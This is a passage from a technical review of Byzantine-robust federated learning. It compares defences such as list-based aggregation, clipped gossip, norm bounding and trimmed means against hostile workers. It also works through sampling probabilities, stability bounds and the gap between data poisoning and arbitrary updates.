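| Only five of the ten classes | 82.8% | 63.6% |
| Only two of the ten classes | 16.0% | 10.2% |

Changes in appearance did limited damage, but missing classes did much more. A server whose trusted images show only two of the ten classes cannot measure how an update affects the other eight. It may even rank a harmful update above a good one, because a model that always guesses one of the two classes scores well on the reference data.

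An honest hospital with unusual patients might receive low scores because its updates do not improve the model's performance on the server's reference data, and the model would then serve those patients badly. This could be hard to spot in a real system because the provider would have to know which groups were missing from that data.

Collecting better data may defeat the purpose of federated learning. Some earlier methods require the server to have a representative sample of every device's data, which Molodtsov and colleagues consider unrealistic and damaging to privacy. Liu, Shan and colleagues argue that in privacy-sensitive applications, the server may not be able to obtain a reference dataset at all.

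### Returning several models instead of one

A server without trusted data can still learn from mostly corrupted reports if it may give more than one answer. This approach is called list-decodable learning, and Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant introduced it for mostly corrupted data in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017). Suppose only 20% of the reports are honest. The attacker can arrange the rest into four more groups of the same size, each as plausible as the honest one. Nobody can tell which of the five groups is genuine, but a list with one answer for each group contains a good one. The length of the list is typically proportional to 1/α, where α is the honest share of the reports.

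Somebody must then choose from the list. According to Zhao and Wan, Charikar and colleagues showed that the number of clean examples needed to choose grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so choosing among 100 candidates takes about twice as many as choosing among ten.

Liu, Shan and colleagues applied the idea to federated learning. Their server keeps a list of q models and has no data of its own. In each round:

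1. The server picks one model from the list and one worker, both at random, and sends the model to the worker.
2. The worker trains the model and returns an update. The server applies the update and adds the resulting model to the list, which now has q + 1 models.
3. The server sends the whole list to all workers. Each honest worker votes for the model with the lowest error on its own validation data, while hostile workers vote however they like.
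4. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

The vote protects a good model without requiring an honest majority. In the main experiments, 14 of 35 workers were honest and the list had two models, so each vote was among three. If all 14 honest workers choose the same model, the 21 hostile workers cannot get it deleted, because they would need to give each of the other two models at least 14 votes, or 28 in total. In general, the list size q must be at least 1/α, rounded down, where α is the fraction of workers who are honest.

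This argument works only if the honest workers agree. If seven of them prefer one good model and seven another, the hostile workers can protect a bad model with 14 votes and still have seven left. The proof therefore assumes that all honest workers draw their data from the same distribution and can estimate a model's error accurately. It guarantees a good model's survival only when that model is clearly better than the others. When the leading models are about equally good, losing one of them does little harm.

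Training is slow because a round helps only if the server happens to pick both the best model and an honest worker. With 40% of workers honest and two models on the list, the probability is 0.4/2, or 20%. With 20% honest and five models, it is 4%. The server also uses just one worker's update per round, although all workers have to download and test every model. In preliminary tests by Liu, Shan and colleagues, a version that combines updates from many workers mostly improved accuracy.

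With 60% of workers hostile, the original list-based method reached at least 71% accuracy on FEMNIST and at least 50% on CIFAR-10 under all six attacks. Norm bounding did better when hostile workers sent random noise, reaching 78% on FEMNIST and 63% on CIFAR-10, compared with 71% and 51% for the list-based method. However, norm bounding collapsed under several of the other attacks, while the list-based method did not fail catastrophically under any of them.

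These figures are for the model on the final list with the highest average result when tested on all the workers' data. In practice, each worker would test the models on its own data and keep the one it preferred. That lets a hospital choose without trusting the server or the other hospitals, but different hospitals may choose different models. A company that wants to release one model to new users would still need trusted data or some other basis for choosing.

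### Relying on one's own model

An honest worker that trains without a server can also rely on its own model and data, though it cannot tell which of its neighbours are honest. ClippedGossip uses this by limiting how far each neighbour can pull a worker away from its own model.

Suppose a worker's model has a single parameter, currently 5, and a neighbour reports 1,000. If the worker caps differences at 2 and gives this neighbour a weight of 0.2, the neighbour can move the parameter by only 0.4. An honest neighbour who reports 6 moves it by 0.2. In symbols, worker i replaces its model xᵢ with

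Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · (xᵢ + clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ)),

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to worker j, the weights add up to 1, and clip shortens any difference longer than τᵢ to that length.

If a worker sets its cap τᵢ to zero, it trains alone, which protects it from hostile neighbours but also deprives it of help from honest ones. Raising the cap allows more help and more harm. He et al. object that earlier methods for such networks came without evidence that they worked better than training alone. Users of reference data face the same objection.

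Their guarantee depends on the largest total weight that any honest worker gives to hostile neighbours, written δ, and on γ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the honest workers are connected to one another. In each round, the average squared distance between the honest workers' models and their common average shrinks at least by the factor

(1 − γ + c√δ)²,

where c is a constant. Honest workers are sure to move closer together only if γ is greater than c√δ.

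He et al. tested this relationship in an experiment where honest workers tried to agree on a common value while hostile workers attacked. The median and the trimmed mean produced large errors even when hostile neighbours had little weight (small δ) and the honest workers were well connected (large γ). ClippedGossip's errors were smaller throughout. These errors stayed low while δ/γ² was small and then rose almost in proportion to it, whereas neither δ nor γ alone predicted them well.

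Workers can also test the models they receive on their own data. He and colleagues describe an earlier method in which a worker keeps only the neighbours' models that perform well on its own examples. According to them, this works only if all honest workers have data from the same distribution. Otherwise, a useful model from a neighbour with different data looks bad.

### How fake workers still cause harm

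None of these methods protects against an attacker who can add unlimited fake workers. Suppose an attacker adds 99,000 fakes to a system with 1,000 honest workers, so that only 1% of workers are honest. The list-based method would then require the server to keep at least 100 models, and the chance of picking both the best model and an honest worker would be as low as 1 in 10,000 per round. The server would also have to know that at least 1% of workers were honest, and an attacker could make any such figure wrong by adding more accounts.

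Methods with reference data cope better, but they are still vulnerable. In Bant's guarantee, the number of rounds needed to reduce one of the main error terms to a given size is proportional to the total number of workers divided by the number of honest ones, so the 99,000 fakes would multiply it by 100. Molodtsov and colleagues remove this factor in a second version, AutoBant, which searches for the combination of weights that most reduces the error on the reference data. Their proof assumes that the server finds the best combination exactly. In practice, the search left small weights on hostile workers, and AutoBant did worse than Bant against label flipping, random vectors and Little Is Enough in the test on atrial fibrillation.

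ClippedGossip limits each neighbour's influence separately, so an attacker can gain more influence by adding fake neighbours. Lie He and colleagues, who proposed the method, treat such Sybil attacks as a separate problem. Digital signatures can prove who sent a message, but they require every worker to have a unique identity that all the others know. Some proposals verify that each account belongs to a different person, and others use a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together.

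A blockchain can guard against fake identities by tying influence to something scarce, such as computing power or money that participants deposit as a stake. An attacker then gains nothing by splitting one deposit among a thousand accounts. But the usual designs still need an honest majority, because they are secure only while honest participants hold most of the resource, or more than two thirds of it in some cases.

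## How many attackers take part in a training round

The three positions differ first on the number of attackers in a round. A server combines updates only from the workers it selects for each round, so the hostile share among them can differ widely from the share in the whole population. If one phone in 10,000 is hostile and the server selects 50, the hostile share in that round is either zero or at least 2%.

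When the server selects workers at random from a large population, the number of hostile workers in a round approximately follows a binomial distribution. For a hostile share p and a sample of s workers, the probability of exactly k hostile workers is

C(s, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ˢ⁻ᵏ,

where C(s, k) is the number of ways to choose k workers out of s. The approximation is accurate when the server selects a small fraction of all workers. In cross-silo learning everyone takes part in every round, so the two shares are always equal.

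| Hostile share of all workers | Workers sampled | Rounds with at least one hostile worker | Rounds with at least half hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 89% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 50 | Almost all | 0.0002% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 0.5% | Practically none |

A training round can lack an honest majority even when most workers are honest. If 20% of workers are hostile and the server samples ten per round, hostile workers supply at least half the updates in about 33 of every 1,000 rounds. The median and similar rules have no guarantees in those rounds, and one such round may be enough to ruin the model. Sampling 50 workers cuts the rate to about two rounds in a million.

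If 0.01% of clients are hostile, almost every round includes none of the hostile ones, but training takes many rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the server makes 50,000 selections and picks a hostile client five times on average. The chance that it picks at least one is about 99%.

### Plain averaging when attackers are rare

Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that plain averaging is highly robust in deployed systems under roughly these conditions. In their FEMNIST experiment, the server selected 50 workers in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of workers are hostile, the chance of selecting at least one over the 500 rounds is about 92%, and half of all training runs would have selected one by round 139.

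Their results still show small losses because they score each model by its best round. A model that reaches 80% accuracy by round 200 still scores 80% even if an enormous update then reduces it to random guessing for the remaining 300 rounds.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues instead average the loss of accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds, which in this example are rounds 451 to 500, when the model is useless. A provider that wants to continue training can't rely on saving the best version, because the next hostile update will ruin the restored model too. If the provider detects and undoes every ruined round, it is already filtering updates rather than relying on plain averaging.

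Shejwalkar and colleagues found that selecting more workers per round strengthens model poisoning against plain averaging. They selected 25 or 50 workers in their main experiments but note that production systems may select up to 5,000. If 0.01% of workers were hostile, 39% of rounds that size would include an attacker, and the chance of ten rounds in a row without one would be below 1%. Training would probably fail before the model had learned much, so even the best accuracy it reached would be poor.

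The claim that plain averaging is safe in deployment is therefore too strong. It is reasonable against data poisoners, who cannot send arbitrarily large updates. Against model poisoning, the claim depends on sampling few clients per round, training for a short time, and the provider saving the best version of the model.

### What a limit on update size changes

Norm bounding removes most of this danger. If 50 workers report and the server caps the length of every update at τ, one hostile worker contributes at most τ/50 to the average. Five hostile selections in 1,000 rounds contribute at most τ/10 in total. The damage then depends on the share of updates that are hostile, and no longer on whether an attacker is ever selected. The tests with norm bounding are therefore much better evidence for the realistic position than the tests with plain averaging. Small effects can still add up, as in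 the 5,000-round run where norm bounding lost up to five points.

A limit on update size also affects whether the number of hostile workers matters or only their share. Suppose an attacker controls ten phones and the server makes 50,000 selections. If the population is 100,000 phones, about five of those selections will be hostile. If the population is a billion, the chance of even one hostile selection is about 1 in 2,000. For a fixed number of selections, the server therefore selects the attacker's phones less often when the population is larger.

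If the provider instead trains until every phone has taken part once, the server will select all ten hostile phones, however large the population. Their ten updates can ruin an averaged model whether there are 100,000 honest phones or a billion, unless the updates are limited, in which case they matter less as the population grows.

Backdoors may be an exception. Honest workers' data rarely contain the attacker's trigger, so their updates may do little to counteract the backdoor, however many honest workers there are.

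### When an attacker needs 71 workers out of 100

Chen, Zhao and colleagues argue that published attacks assume too much, using an example in which the server randomly selects ten of 100 workers each round. They calculate that at least 71 of the 100 must be hostile for a round to include four or more hostile workers with 99% probability.

The exact answer is 69. The binomial formula gives 71 because it wrongly allows the server to select the same worker twice in one round, which matters in a population this small. The table gives exact probabilities for other numbers of hostile workers.

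| Hostile workers out of 100 | Rounds with at least four hostile out of ten | Rounds with at least five hostile out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| 20 | 11% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 63% | 36% |
| 69 | 99% | 95% |

The answer is so high mainly because the attacker must succeed in 99% of rounds. With 40 hostile workers, the server already selects four on average. Plain averaging fails with one hostile worker, and defeating the median's guarantee takes five, so four out of ten is not a critical number for the rules discussed so far. If an attacker controlled 20 workers, the server would select at least five of them in about 25 of every 1,000 rounds, and the attacker could behave honestly until such a round.

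An attacker needs about 70 workers only if the attack requires at least four hostile workers in nearly every round. This could be true of an attack whose effect is small and fades whenever honest workers dominate. Chen, Zhao and colleagues fairly criticize experiments that place a fixed number of attackers in every round, but their argument does not show that an attacker with fewer workers is harmless.

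Their second example is weaker. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.001% when the server selects a tenth of the workers each round, but this figure (0.1⁵ = 0.00001) is the probability that the server selects one particular worker five times in a row. If the attacker controls ten of the 100 workers, the server selects at least one of them in 67% of rounds, and the probability that this happens five times in a row is about 13%.

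### How many workers the server should sample

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani et al., 2024) calculates how many workers a server must sample per round to keep an honest majority throughout training. It starts with a server that samples one worker per round. Training is then safe only if the server picks an honest worker in all T rounds, which has probability (1 − p)ᵀ when a fraction p of workers is hostile. With 1% of workers hostile and 1,000 rounds, this probability is about 0.004%.

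For larger samples, they derive a sufficient size. To keep the risk of losing the honest majority in any of T rounds below ε, the server can sample

ln(4T/ε)/D + 2 workers, where D = ½ · ln(1/(4p(1 − p))),

with the first term rounded up. D approaches zero as the hostile share p approaches one half, so the required sample grows without limit. The table applies the formula to 1,000 rounds and a risk of 1%.

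| Hostile share of all workers | Sufficient sample |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28 |
| 20% | 60 |
| 30% | 150 |
| 40% | 634 |

The formula does not depend on the total number of workers. A server that samples 60 workers is as well protected in a population of a billion as in one of 10,000, as long as at most 20% of the population is hostile. If a system has fewer workers than the formula requires, the server can select all of them.

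The formula is somewhat cautious. By the binomial calculation, sampling 50 workers would reduce the risk to about 0.2% over 1,000 rounds when 20% of workers are hostile. Allouah and colleagues also prove that, if the server samples uniformly at random, the required sample size can be at most a constant factor smaller than the formula gives. In their FEMNIST experiment, 30 of 150 workers were hostile, training lasted 500 rounds, and the server used the trimmed mean with nearest neighbour mixing. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 workers, while the formula gives 57.

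A bare honest majority is also not enough for good accuracy. The server must set its aggregation rule for the largest number of hostile workers it might draw in an unlucky round, which can be far above the average. In another experiment, 15 of 150 workers were hostile. The smallest sample that met the formula was 26 workers, and the server had to allow for 11 of them being hostile. That is 42% of the sample, although the true hostile share was 10%. This raises the lower bound on the robustness coefficient, f/(n − 2f), from 0.125 to 2.75.

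Sampling more workers in each round brings the assumed share of attackers closer to the true share, but the benefit levels off. Allouah and colleagues found that with 1,000 workers, 20% of them hostile, and 500 rounds, sampling about 200 workers per round gives an error guarantee of the same order as sampling all of them.

Sampling more workers helps rules that need an honest majority but harms plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that sample size made no noticeable difference under robust rules, but they tested this with only 1% of workers hostile. At that level, a hostile majority is extremely unlikely even in a sample of 25, so their finding does not carry over to cases where 20% of workers are hostile.

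### Surviving a round with a hostile majority

A server can also limit the harm from unlucky rounds instead of trying to avoid them. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) do this in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* by capping how much a worker's reported gradient can change between rounds.

In most rounds, each worker reports the difference between its gradients at the new and previous versions of the model. If the loss is smooth, a small change to the model changes an honest worker's gradient only slightly, so the server scales down any difference larger than a fixed multiple of the distance the model just moved. It then combines the differences with a robust rule and adds the result to its running estimate of the gradient. Even if every sampled worker is hostile, they can shift the estimate only by a limited amount in that round. The proof covers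 a server that usually samples only one worker, who may be Byzantine.

Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method on a simple classification task with 15 honest and five hostile workers, sampling four per round. The hostile workers behaved honestly except when they were in the majority, when they pushed the model back towards its starting point. At least three of the four sampled workers are hostile in only 3.2% of rounds, but without the limit the model still remained stuck at the start. With the limit, it converged to the best solution. Because these attackers behave honestly in about 97% of rounds, a server that checked past rounds for suspicious behaviour would have found little.

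The researchers also trained neural networks on MNIST, again with five hostile workers out of 20 but with different data on each worker. None of the robust rules they tested withstood this attack without the limit. For these networks, they added the limit to a different training method, for which they have no proof.

The main proof requires that fewer than half of all workers be hostile, so the method still needs an honest majority in the population. It also requires the server, in occasional rounds, to collect full gradients without the limit from a sample large enough to rule out a hostile majority. A sample of more than twice the number of hostile workers is enough. In a population of a million phones, that means just over 200 phones if 0.01% are hostile, but more than 400,000 if 20% are.

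Allouah and colleagues object that the remaining error may be large. When workers have different data, the error bound is inversely proportional to how often the large rounds occur. If 1% of rounds are large, the bound is about 100 times higher than if all were. When all honest workers have the same data, this part of the error is zero.

### When selection favours the attacker

All these calculations assume that every worker is equally likely to be selected. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that lost connections do not affect robustness, because hostile and honest phones drop out equally often. That may be true of hijacked phones, but someone who runs fake workers on a computer can keep them available all day.

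Suppose 5% of workers are hostile and always available, while each honest worker is available a fifth of the time. Hostile workers then make up about 21% of those the server can choose from. In a sample of ten, the chance that at least half are hostile is about 4 in 100, compared with about 6 in 100,000 if all workers were equally available.

A worker's speed can also affect whether it takes part. Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe servers that leave out workers that take too long to train or upload, which would favour an attacker with fast machines. But they also note that some attacks need extra computation, which slows hostile workers down. Malinovsky and colleagues leave non-uniform selection to future research.

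### Evidence on the real share

The arithmetic assumes a share of hostile participants and can't be used to estimate it. Even the shares that researchers describe as practical range from 0.01% to 10%.

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) give a much higher figure in *FedGuard*, writing that more than 90% of registered accounts in certain mobile operating systems may already be compromised. Their source is a 2019 paper by Yuan and colleagues, *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations*. They use the figure to motivate a defence that they test with up to 90% of workers hostile.

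That paper is about fake accounts on social networks, which attackers create, whereas a compromised account on a mobile operating system belongs to a genuine user. The share of fakes may also be much higher among new registrations than among active accounts, because networks delete many of the fakes they detect. A fake account becomes a hostile worker only if it can join the training and pass any checks on the device. The citation therefore does not support the claim that 90% of workers in a federated-learning system might be hostile.

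None of these figures comes from counting hostile workers in a running system, and the right defence depends on which figure is most accurate. If 0.01% of workers are hostile, a limit on update size may be enough to protect overall accuracy. At 20%, the server needs a robust rule and a sample of about 50 workers or more. At 90%, a sample of ten would have an honest majority in fewer than two rounds in 10,000, so the server would need trusted data or another way to handle a hostile majority. Providers could narrow the range by publishing how many devices fail their security checks, although that count would miss hostile devices that pass.

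## Whether arbitrary updates do more harm than poisoned data

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that, for a broad class of training problems, defending against arbitrary updates (Byzantine failure) is not "an overkill with respect to data poisoning". The question matters because most hostile workers may be able to corrupt only their data. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for ten times as many data poisoners as model poisoners, because corrupting data does not require control of the device.

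### The least harm that poisoned data can do

Farhadkhani and colleagues consider data poisoners who control all the data of up to f of the n workers. The server tries to find the model θ that minimises Q(θ), the honest workers' average loss. A model's excess loss is Q(θ) minus the minimum of Q.

Their results depend on two constants. One is ζ², the same cap on the variance of the honest workers' gradients that Allouah and colleagues call G². The other, μ, describes how steep the loss is away from its minimum:

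‖∇Q(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ · (excess loss of θ).

If μ is large, the gradient can be small only where the model is almost as good as possible. Strongly convex losses satisfy this condition, as do some non-convex losses.

The researchers proved that, up to a constant factor, no algorithm can guarantee an excess loss below (f/n) · ζ²/μ. Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the server. In an example with ten workers, two of which may be poisoned, the model has one parameter, θ. Each worker's data consist of a single number x, with loss ½(θ − x)², so μ is 1. Eight workers hold x = 0 and two hold x = 2.

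- The two workers holding 2 may be the poisoned ones. All the honest workers then hold 0, and the best θ is 0.
- Two of the workers holding 0 may be the poisoned ones. The honest workers are then six with 0 and two with 2, and the best θ is 0.5.

The variance of the honest gradients is 0 in the first situation and 0.75 in the second, so both are allowed when ζ² is 1. Every worker computes its updates correctly from the data it holds, so the server receives the same messages either way. The server's best compromise is θ = 0.25, which has an excess loss of 1/32 in both situations. For general n and f, the same calculation gives an excess loss of ⅛ · f/(n − f) · ζ²/μ.

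Poisoned data can also slow training. When workers compute gradients from random examples, sampling noise can hide the attack. The proof uses a large value that appears so rarely in honest data that f poisoned workers can fake or hide it without being detected. The number of rounds needed to overcome the noise grows in proportion to (1 + f)/n. With nine poisoned workers, overcoming the noise takes on the order of ten times as many rounds as with none.

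### The matching guarantee against Byzantine workers

Byzantine workers can do everything that data poisoners can, so these limits apply to them too. To find out whether they can do more harm, Farhadkhani and colleagues analysed a method in which each worker sends its momentum, a running average of its gradients that smooths out sampling noise. The server combines the momenta with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. Against f Byzantine workers, the excess loss falls to the order of (f/n) · ζ²/μ, the same order as the minimum under data poisoning.

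The result requires f to stay a fixed margin below n/2. The honest workers' gradients must also change with the parameters at a rate of at most L. The number of rounds matches the lower bound only if L/μ is bounded. Otherwise the part due to sampling noise contains an extra factor of L/μ, which the researchers conjecture is unavoidable.

Defending only against arbitrary data poisoning therefore cannot improve the guarantee by more than a constant factor, but that factor may be large. In the example with ten workers, the lower bound is about 0.03, while the proven upper bound for the trimmed mean approaches 12 after many rounds. Some of this gap probably comes from loose steps in the proof, so it does not show that Byzantine workers do hundreds of times more damage. The damage could still differ enough to matter in practice.

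The same work compares two ways of distributing false data. Suppose an attacker can falsify a tenth of all the data. If the false data fill a tenth of the workers, the unavoidable error is of order 0.1 · ζ²/μ. If they make up a tenth of every worker's data, it is of order 0.1 · σ²/μ, where σ² bounds the variance of gradients from individual examples within one worker. Concentrating the false data is therefore more harmful when gradients vary more between workers than between examples within a worker. The best possible order can be achieved in either case if each worker takes a trimmed mean of its own examples' gradients and the server then trims the workers' updates.

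These results cover only untargeted attacks, so they do not show that worst-case defences are equally suitable against backdoors.

### Performance on unseen data

In the comparison above, honest workers draw a fresh example in every round. A hospital with a fixed set of records reuses them many times, and the model may fit those records better than it fits new patients. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* explains why Byzantine workers can widen this gap, called the generalisation error, more than data poisoners can.

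The analysis uses a property called uniform stability. Let S and S′ be two versions of the honest workers' data that differ in one example, and let A(S) be the model that the algorithm A trains on S. The algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for every such pair and every data point z,

𝔼[loss of A(S) on z − loss of A(S′) on z] ≤ ε,

where the expectation covers the algorithm's own random choices. A model that barely depends on any single example cannot have memorised much, and the expected generalisation error is at most ε.

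The server in this analysis uses an aggregation rule called SMEA. It looks for the n − f updates that vary least, measured in the direction where they vary most, and averages them. For convex losses whose gradients have length at most C, the stability ε after T steps of size γ is of order

γC²T · (1/((n − f)m) + added term),

where m is the number of examples per worker. The added term comes from the hostile workers. Under data poisoning it is of order f/(n − f). Under Byzantine failure it is of order √(f/(n − f)), the square root of that quantity, when f is between n/3 and a fixed margin below n/2. Closer to one half, it is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)), which grows without limit. The table shows these expressions for 30 workers.

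| f | Data poisoning, f/(n − f) | Byzantine, √(f/(n − f)) | Byzantine near one half, √(f/(n − 2f)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| 14 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 2.65 |

The two Byzantine expressions differ only by a constant factor when f/n is well below one half, but with 14 hostile workers one is almost three times the other. If 20 honest workers have 100 examples each, the ordinary term 1/((n − f)m) is only 0.0005. Collecting more data would shrink that term but not the one due to the attackers.

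With strongly convex losses, the added term no longer accumulates from step to step. For non-convex losses, which include those of most neural networks, the analysis gives only upper bounds. These are also higher for Byzantine workers than for poisoned data, but that does not prove that Byzantine workers do more damage.

### How a hostile worker makes training unstable

Data poisoners can make training unstable by creating a near-tie in the server's choice of updates. *Tight Stability Bounds* gives an example with three workers, one of which may be hostile, so the server averages the two closest gradients. If each worker has 100 training examples and the gradients are 0, −1 and 0.99, the server averages 0 and 0.99. Changing one of the first worker's training examples can shift its gradient to −0.01, which makes −0.01 and −1 the closest pair. The average then moves from 0.495 to −0.505, reversing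 the direction of the update.

With more workers, such a change can make the server replace up to f of the updates it averages. The damage is limited to this because poisoned updates are still gradients computed from real inputs to the loss function, and their length cannot exceed C.

Byzantine workers can send larger updates than any dataset could produce, and they can also react to what honest workers send. Suppose there are 30 workers, ten of them Byzantine, in a problem where honest gradients lie between −1 and 1. Ten honest workers send 1 and the other ten send −1, so the honest average is 0. The Byzantine workers all send 2. The server selects the set of 20 updates with the lowest variance, which is the ten 1s and the ten 2s. Their average is 1.5, which no dataset could produce.

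Now suppose one example changes, so one honest worker sends 0.99 instead of 1. The hostile workers notice this and switch to sending an enormous number. The server discards their updates and averages the 20 honest ones, which gives almost 0. The model moves steadily in one run and hardly moves in the other, although the honest data differ in just one example out of 2,000.

Under the Byzantine attack in the proof, the two models are 1.5γT apart after T steps. For the same numbers of workers, the proven maximum under data poisoning is about 1.0γT. With 14 hostile workers, the distance is 2.3γT under the Byzantine attack and at most 1.75γT under data poisoning. The Byzantine attack could also be stronger. With ten hostile workers, the server would still accept values just under 3, which would push the models almost 2γT apart.

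Ten data poisoners could mislead the server in this example too. If their data gave gradients of 1, the server would average 20 values of 1 instead of finding the true average of 0. Changing one honest example would barely affect this result, because the poisoners chose their data before training and cannot react. Both runs would move the model in nearly the same wrong direction, so they would stay close together. The two threat models can therefore look alike in an analysis of training error, which measures how far the server's direction is from the right one, and still differ in stability.

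### What happens below one third

The shares of attackers that researchers consider practical are well below one third, and the proof of a large gap no longer works at those shares. For example, if six of 30 workers are hostile, the server averages 24 updates. If the honest workers split into two groups of 12, any 24 updates that include all six hostile ones also include at least six from each honest group. The attackers cannot exclude either group entirely, so they must send more moderate values to get past the filter.

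For this range, *Tight Stability Bounds* proves that the added term can be at least of order f/(n − 2f) under Byzantine failure. That is less than twice f/(n − f), the term for data poisoning. The researchers conjecture that f/(n − 2f) is the true order for gradient descent with SMEA. If they are right, the two threat models differ only by a constant factor, but their best upper bound is √(f/(n − f)). For one hostile worker in 100, the lower bound is 0.0102 and the upper bound is 0.1005, compared with 0.0101 for data poisoning, so the proofs allow a difference anywhere from negligible to about tenfold.

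The evidence for a gap when fewer than a third of workers are hostile comes from experiments. The researchers simulated 15 workers training a one-parameter model for five steps, with between one and seven of the workers hostile. The Byzantine workers watched one honest worker's gradient and, depending on its sign, pushed the parameter up or down as far as the server's rule allowed. They caused substantially more generalisation error than the worst data poisoning did, even when only one to four of the 15 were hostile. Under data poisoning, the measured error closely followed the theoretical bound.

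This simulation is a numerical version of the problem used in the proofs, where each worker has one example and only one worker's example is random. The generalisation error there equals the instability divided by 4(n − f), or by 80 when ten of 30 workers are hostile. The simulation confirms that an adaptive attack can do more harm than poisoned data when the share of hostile workers is low, but it gives little indication of how much harm to expect in a realistic task.

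Earlier experiments on real datasets also found lower test accuracy under Byzantine attacks than under data poisoning. For example, the attack that Fang and colleagues tailored to Krum did far more damage than label flipping. But label flipping is a crude form of data poisoning, so the difference may partly reflect the choice of attack. The proofs rule out that explanation only when at least one third of participants are hostile.

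If the gap matters in practice, a provider could try to close it by restricting hostile workers to data poisoning. *Tight Stability Bounds* suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a worker prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Each worker would commit to a dataset before training and prove that every update came from it. The server would still need a robust rule, because a worker could commit to false data.

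### Acting before or after seeing the data

Unlike a data poisoner, a Byzantine worker in these proofs can send impossible values and can wait to see what others send. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, isolate the effect of timing in a simpler setting, where an algorithm learns from one sample of independent examples. An adaptive adversary sees the sample before corrupting it and may, for example, replace any 10% of the examples. An oblivious adversary must choose its corruptions before anyone draws the sample, so in the same example it may alter the distribution they come from by up to 10%.

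Any algorithm that works against the oblivious adversary can provably be made to work against the adaptive one. The modified algorithm collects a larger sample and runs the original on a random part of it. The adversary sees the whole sample but does not know which examples will be used, so inspecting the sample helps it much less. A server gains the same kind of protection by keeping a fresh random choice secret.

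The method can require much more data. To run on n examples, it needs a sample of order n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴, where d is the number of values to which the adversary could change an example, and ε is the permitted difference in the probability of success. Blanc and Valiant also show that some increase is unavoidable. Suppose the task is to estimate how many of a million possible values a uniform distribution uses, and the adversary may delete examples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about a thousand examples are enough against the oblivious adversary, but about a million are necessary against the adaptive one. With a small sample, the estimate relies on how often values repeat, and an adversary who sees the sample can delete the repeats.

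Timing therefore matters less than it might seem when data are plentiful, but this does not remove the gap in *Tight Stability Bounds*. Blanc and Valiant consider a single act of corruption, whereas Byzantine workers can respond in every round. Blanc and Valiant's remedy would also be impractical if the examples were workers' updates, because n⁴ is already 810,000 for 30 updates. The equivalence has a limit for ordinary samples too. Later research found a task with infinitely many possible values that is learnable against an oblivious adversary who adds examples but not against an adaptive one.

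### When attackers can change only the labels

All the data poisoners so far could choose any data. In the example with loss ½(θ − x)², a poisoner who held x = 1,000,000 could ruin plain averaging while following the algorithm. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study attackers who can change labels but not inputs. Their example is an organisation's email system, where hostile users mark spam as legitimate to mislead the filter.

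Changing labels has a limited effect on the gradient in common classification methods. For softmax regression, a simple classifier that gives each class a probability, this effect has a proven limit that depends only on the number of classes and the size of the inputs. A is the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest average, and ξ is the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and that average.

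If a share δ of the workers is poisoned, plain averaging leaves an error of order δ²A², where the error is the squared length of the honest workers' average gradient. No algorithm that treats all workers alike can guarantee an error below the order of δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ². When honest workers have very different data, A is at most of order ξ, so plain averaging achieves the best possible order.

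The table gives the error bounds for this case in units of ξ², ignoring constant factors. The FABA rule repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average.

| Rule | Order of the error bound | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | δ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| FABA | δ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9.0 |

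Robust rules do badly here because unusual updates may be honest. If only one worker has pictures of the digit 7, its updates differ from all the others, and a rule that discards or shrinks them stops the model from learning 7s. An update computed from mislabelled data may look no more unusual, so filtering may remove useful information without removing the attack.

The table compares upper bounds, which may overstate how badly the robust rules perform, so the experiments matter. Peng and colleagues trained models with ten workers, one of which had flipped labels. When each worker held examples of only one class, every rule lost accuracy, but plain averaging lost the least on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The trimmed mean failed altogether with neural networks. Some loss was unavoidable because the poisoned worker held all the examples of one class.

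The ranking of the aggregation rules depended on how much the workers' data differed. With softmax regression on MNIST and data divided evenly at random, plain averaging was clearly the worst rule, while the robust rules came close to the accuracy reached without an attack. With moderately different data, FABA did best, along with LFighter, a defence designed for label flipping. With neural networks, plain averaging was about as good as the best robust rules under both data splits.

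These results support plain averaging even when the share of data poisoners is well above the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical. They also show that a worst-case defence can be excessive when attackers are weaker than the data poisoners Farhadkhani and colleagues allow. However, plain averaging has this advantage only when attackers cannot alter updates.

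## What it costs to assume too many or too few attackers

A server that uses the trimmed mean, Krum or Bulyan must choose f, the number of hostile workers to allow for, without knowing the true number, h. Its choice may be far from h, since the hostile shares that researchers call practical range from 0.01% to 10%. Proofs usually avoid this problem by assuming f = h. For instance, *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) assumes exactly f misbehaving workers, although h may be lower.

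### A trimmed mean with the wrong f

Suppose ten workers each report one number, and the server drops the f highest and f lowest before averaging the rest. Eight honest workers report 1. The other two are either hostile and report 1,000, or honest with unusual data and report 6. The server should output the average of the honest reports, which is 1 if the two are hostile and 2 if they are honest.

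| f | Output with two hostile workers | Error | Output with two unusual honest workers | Error |
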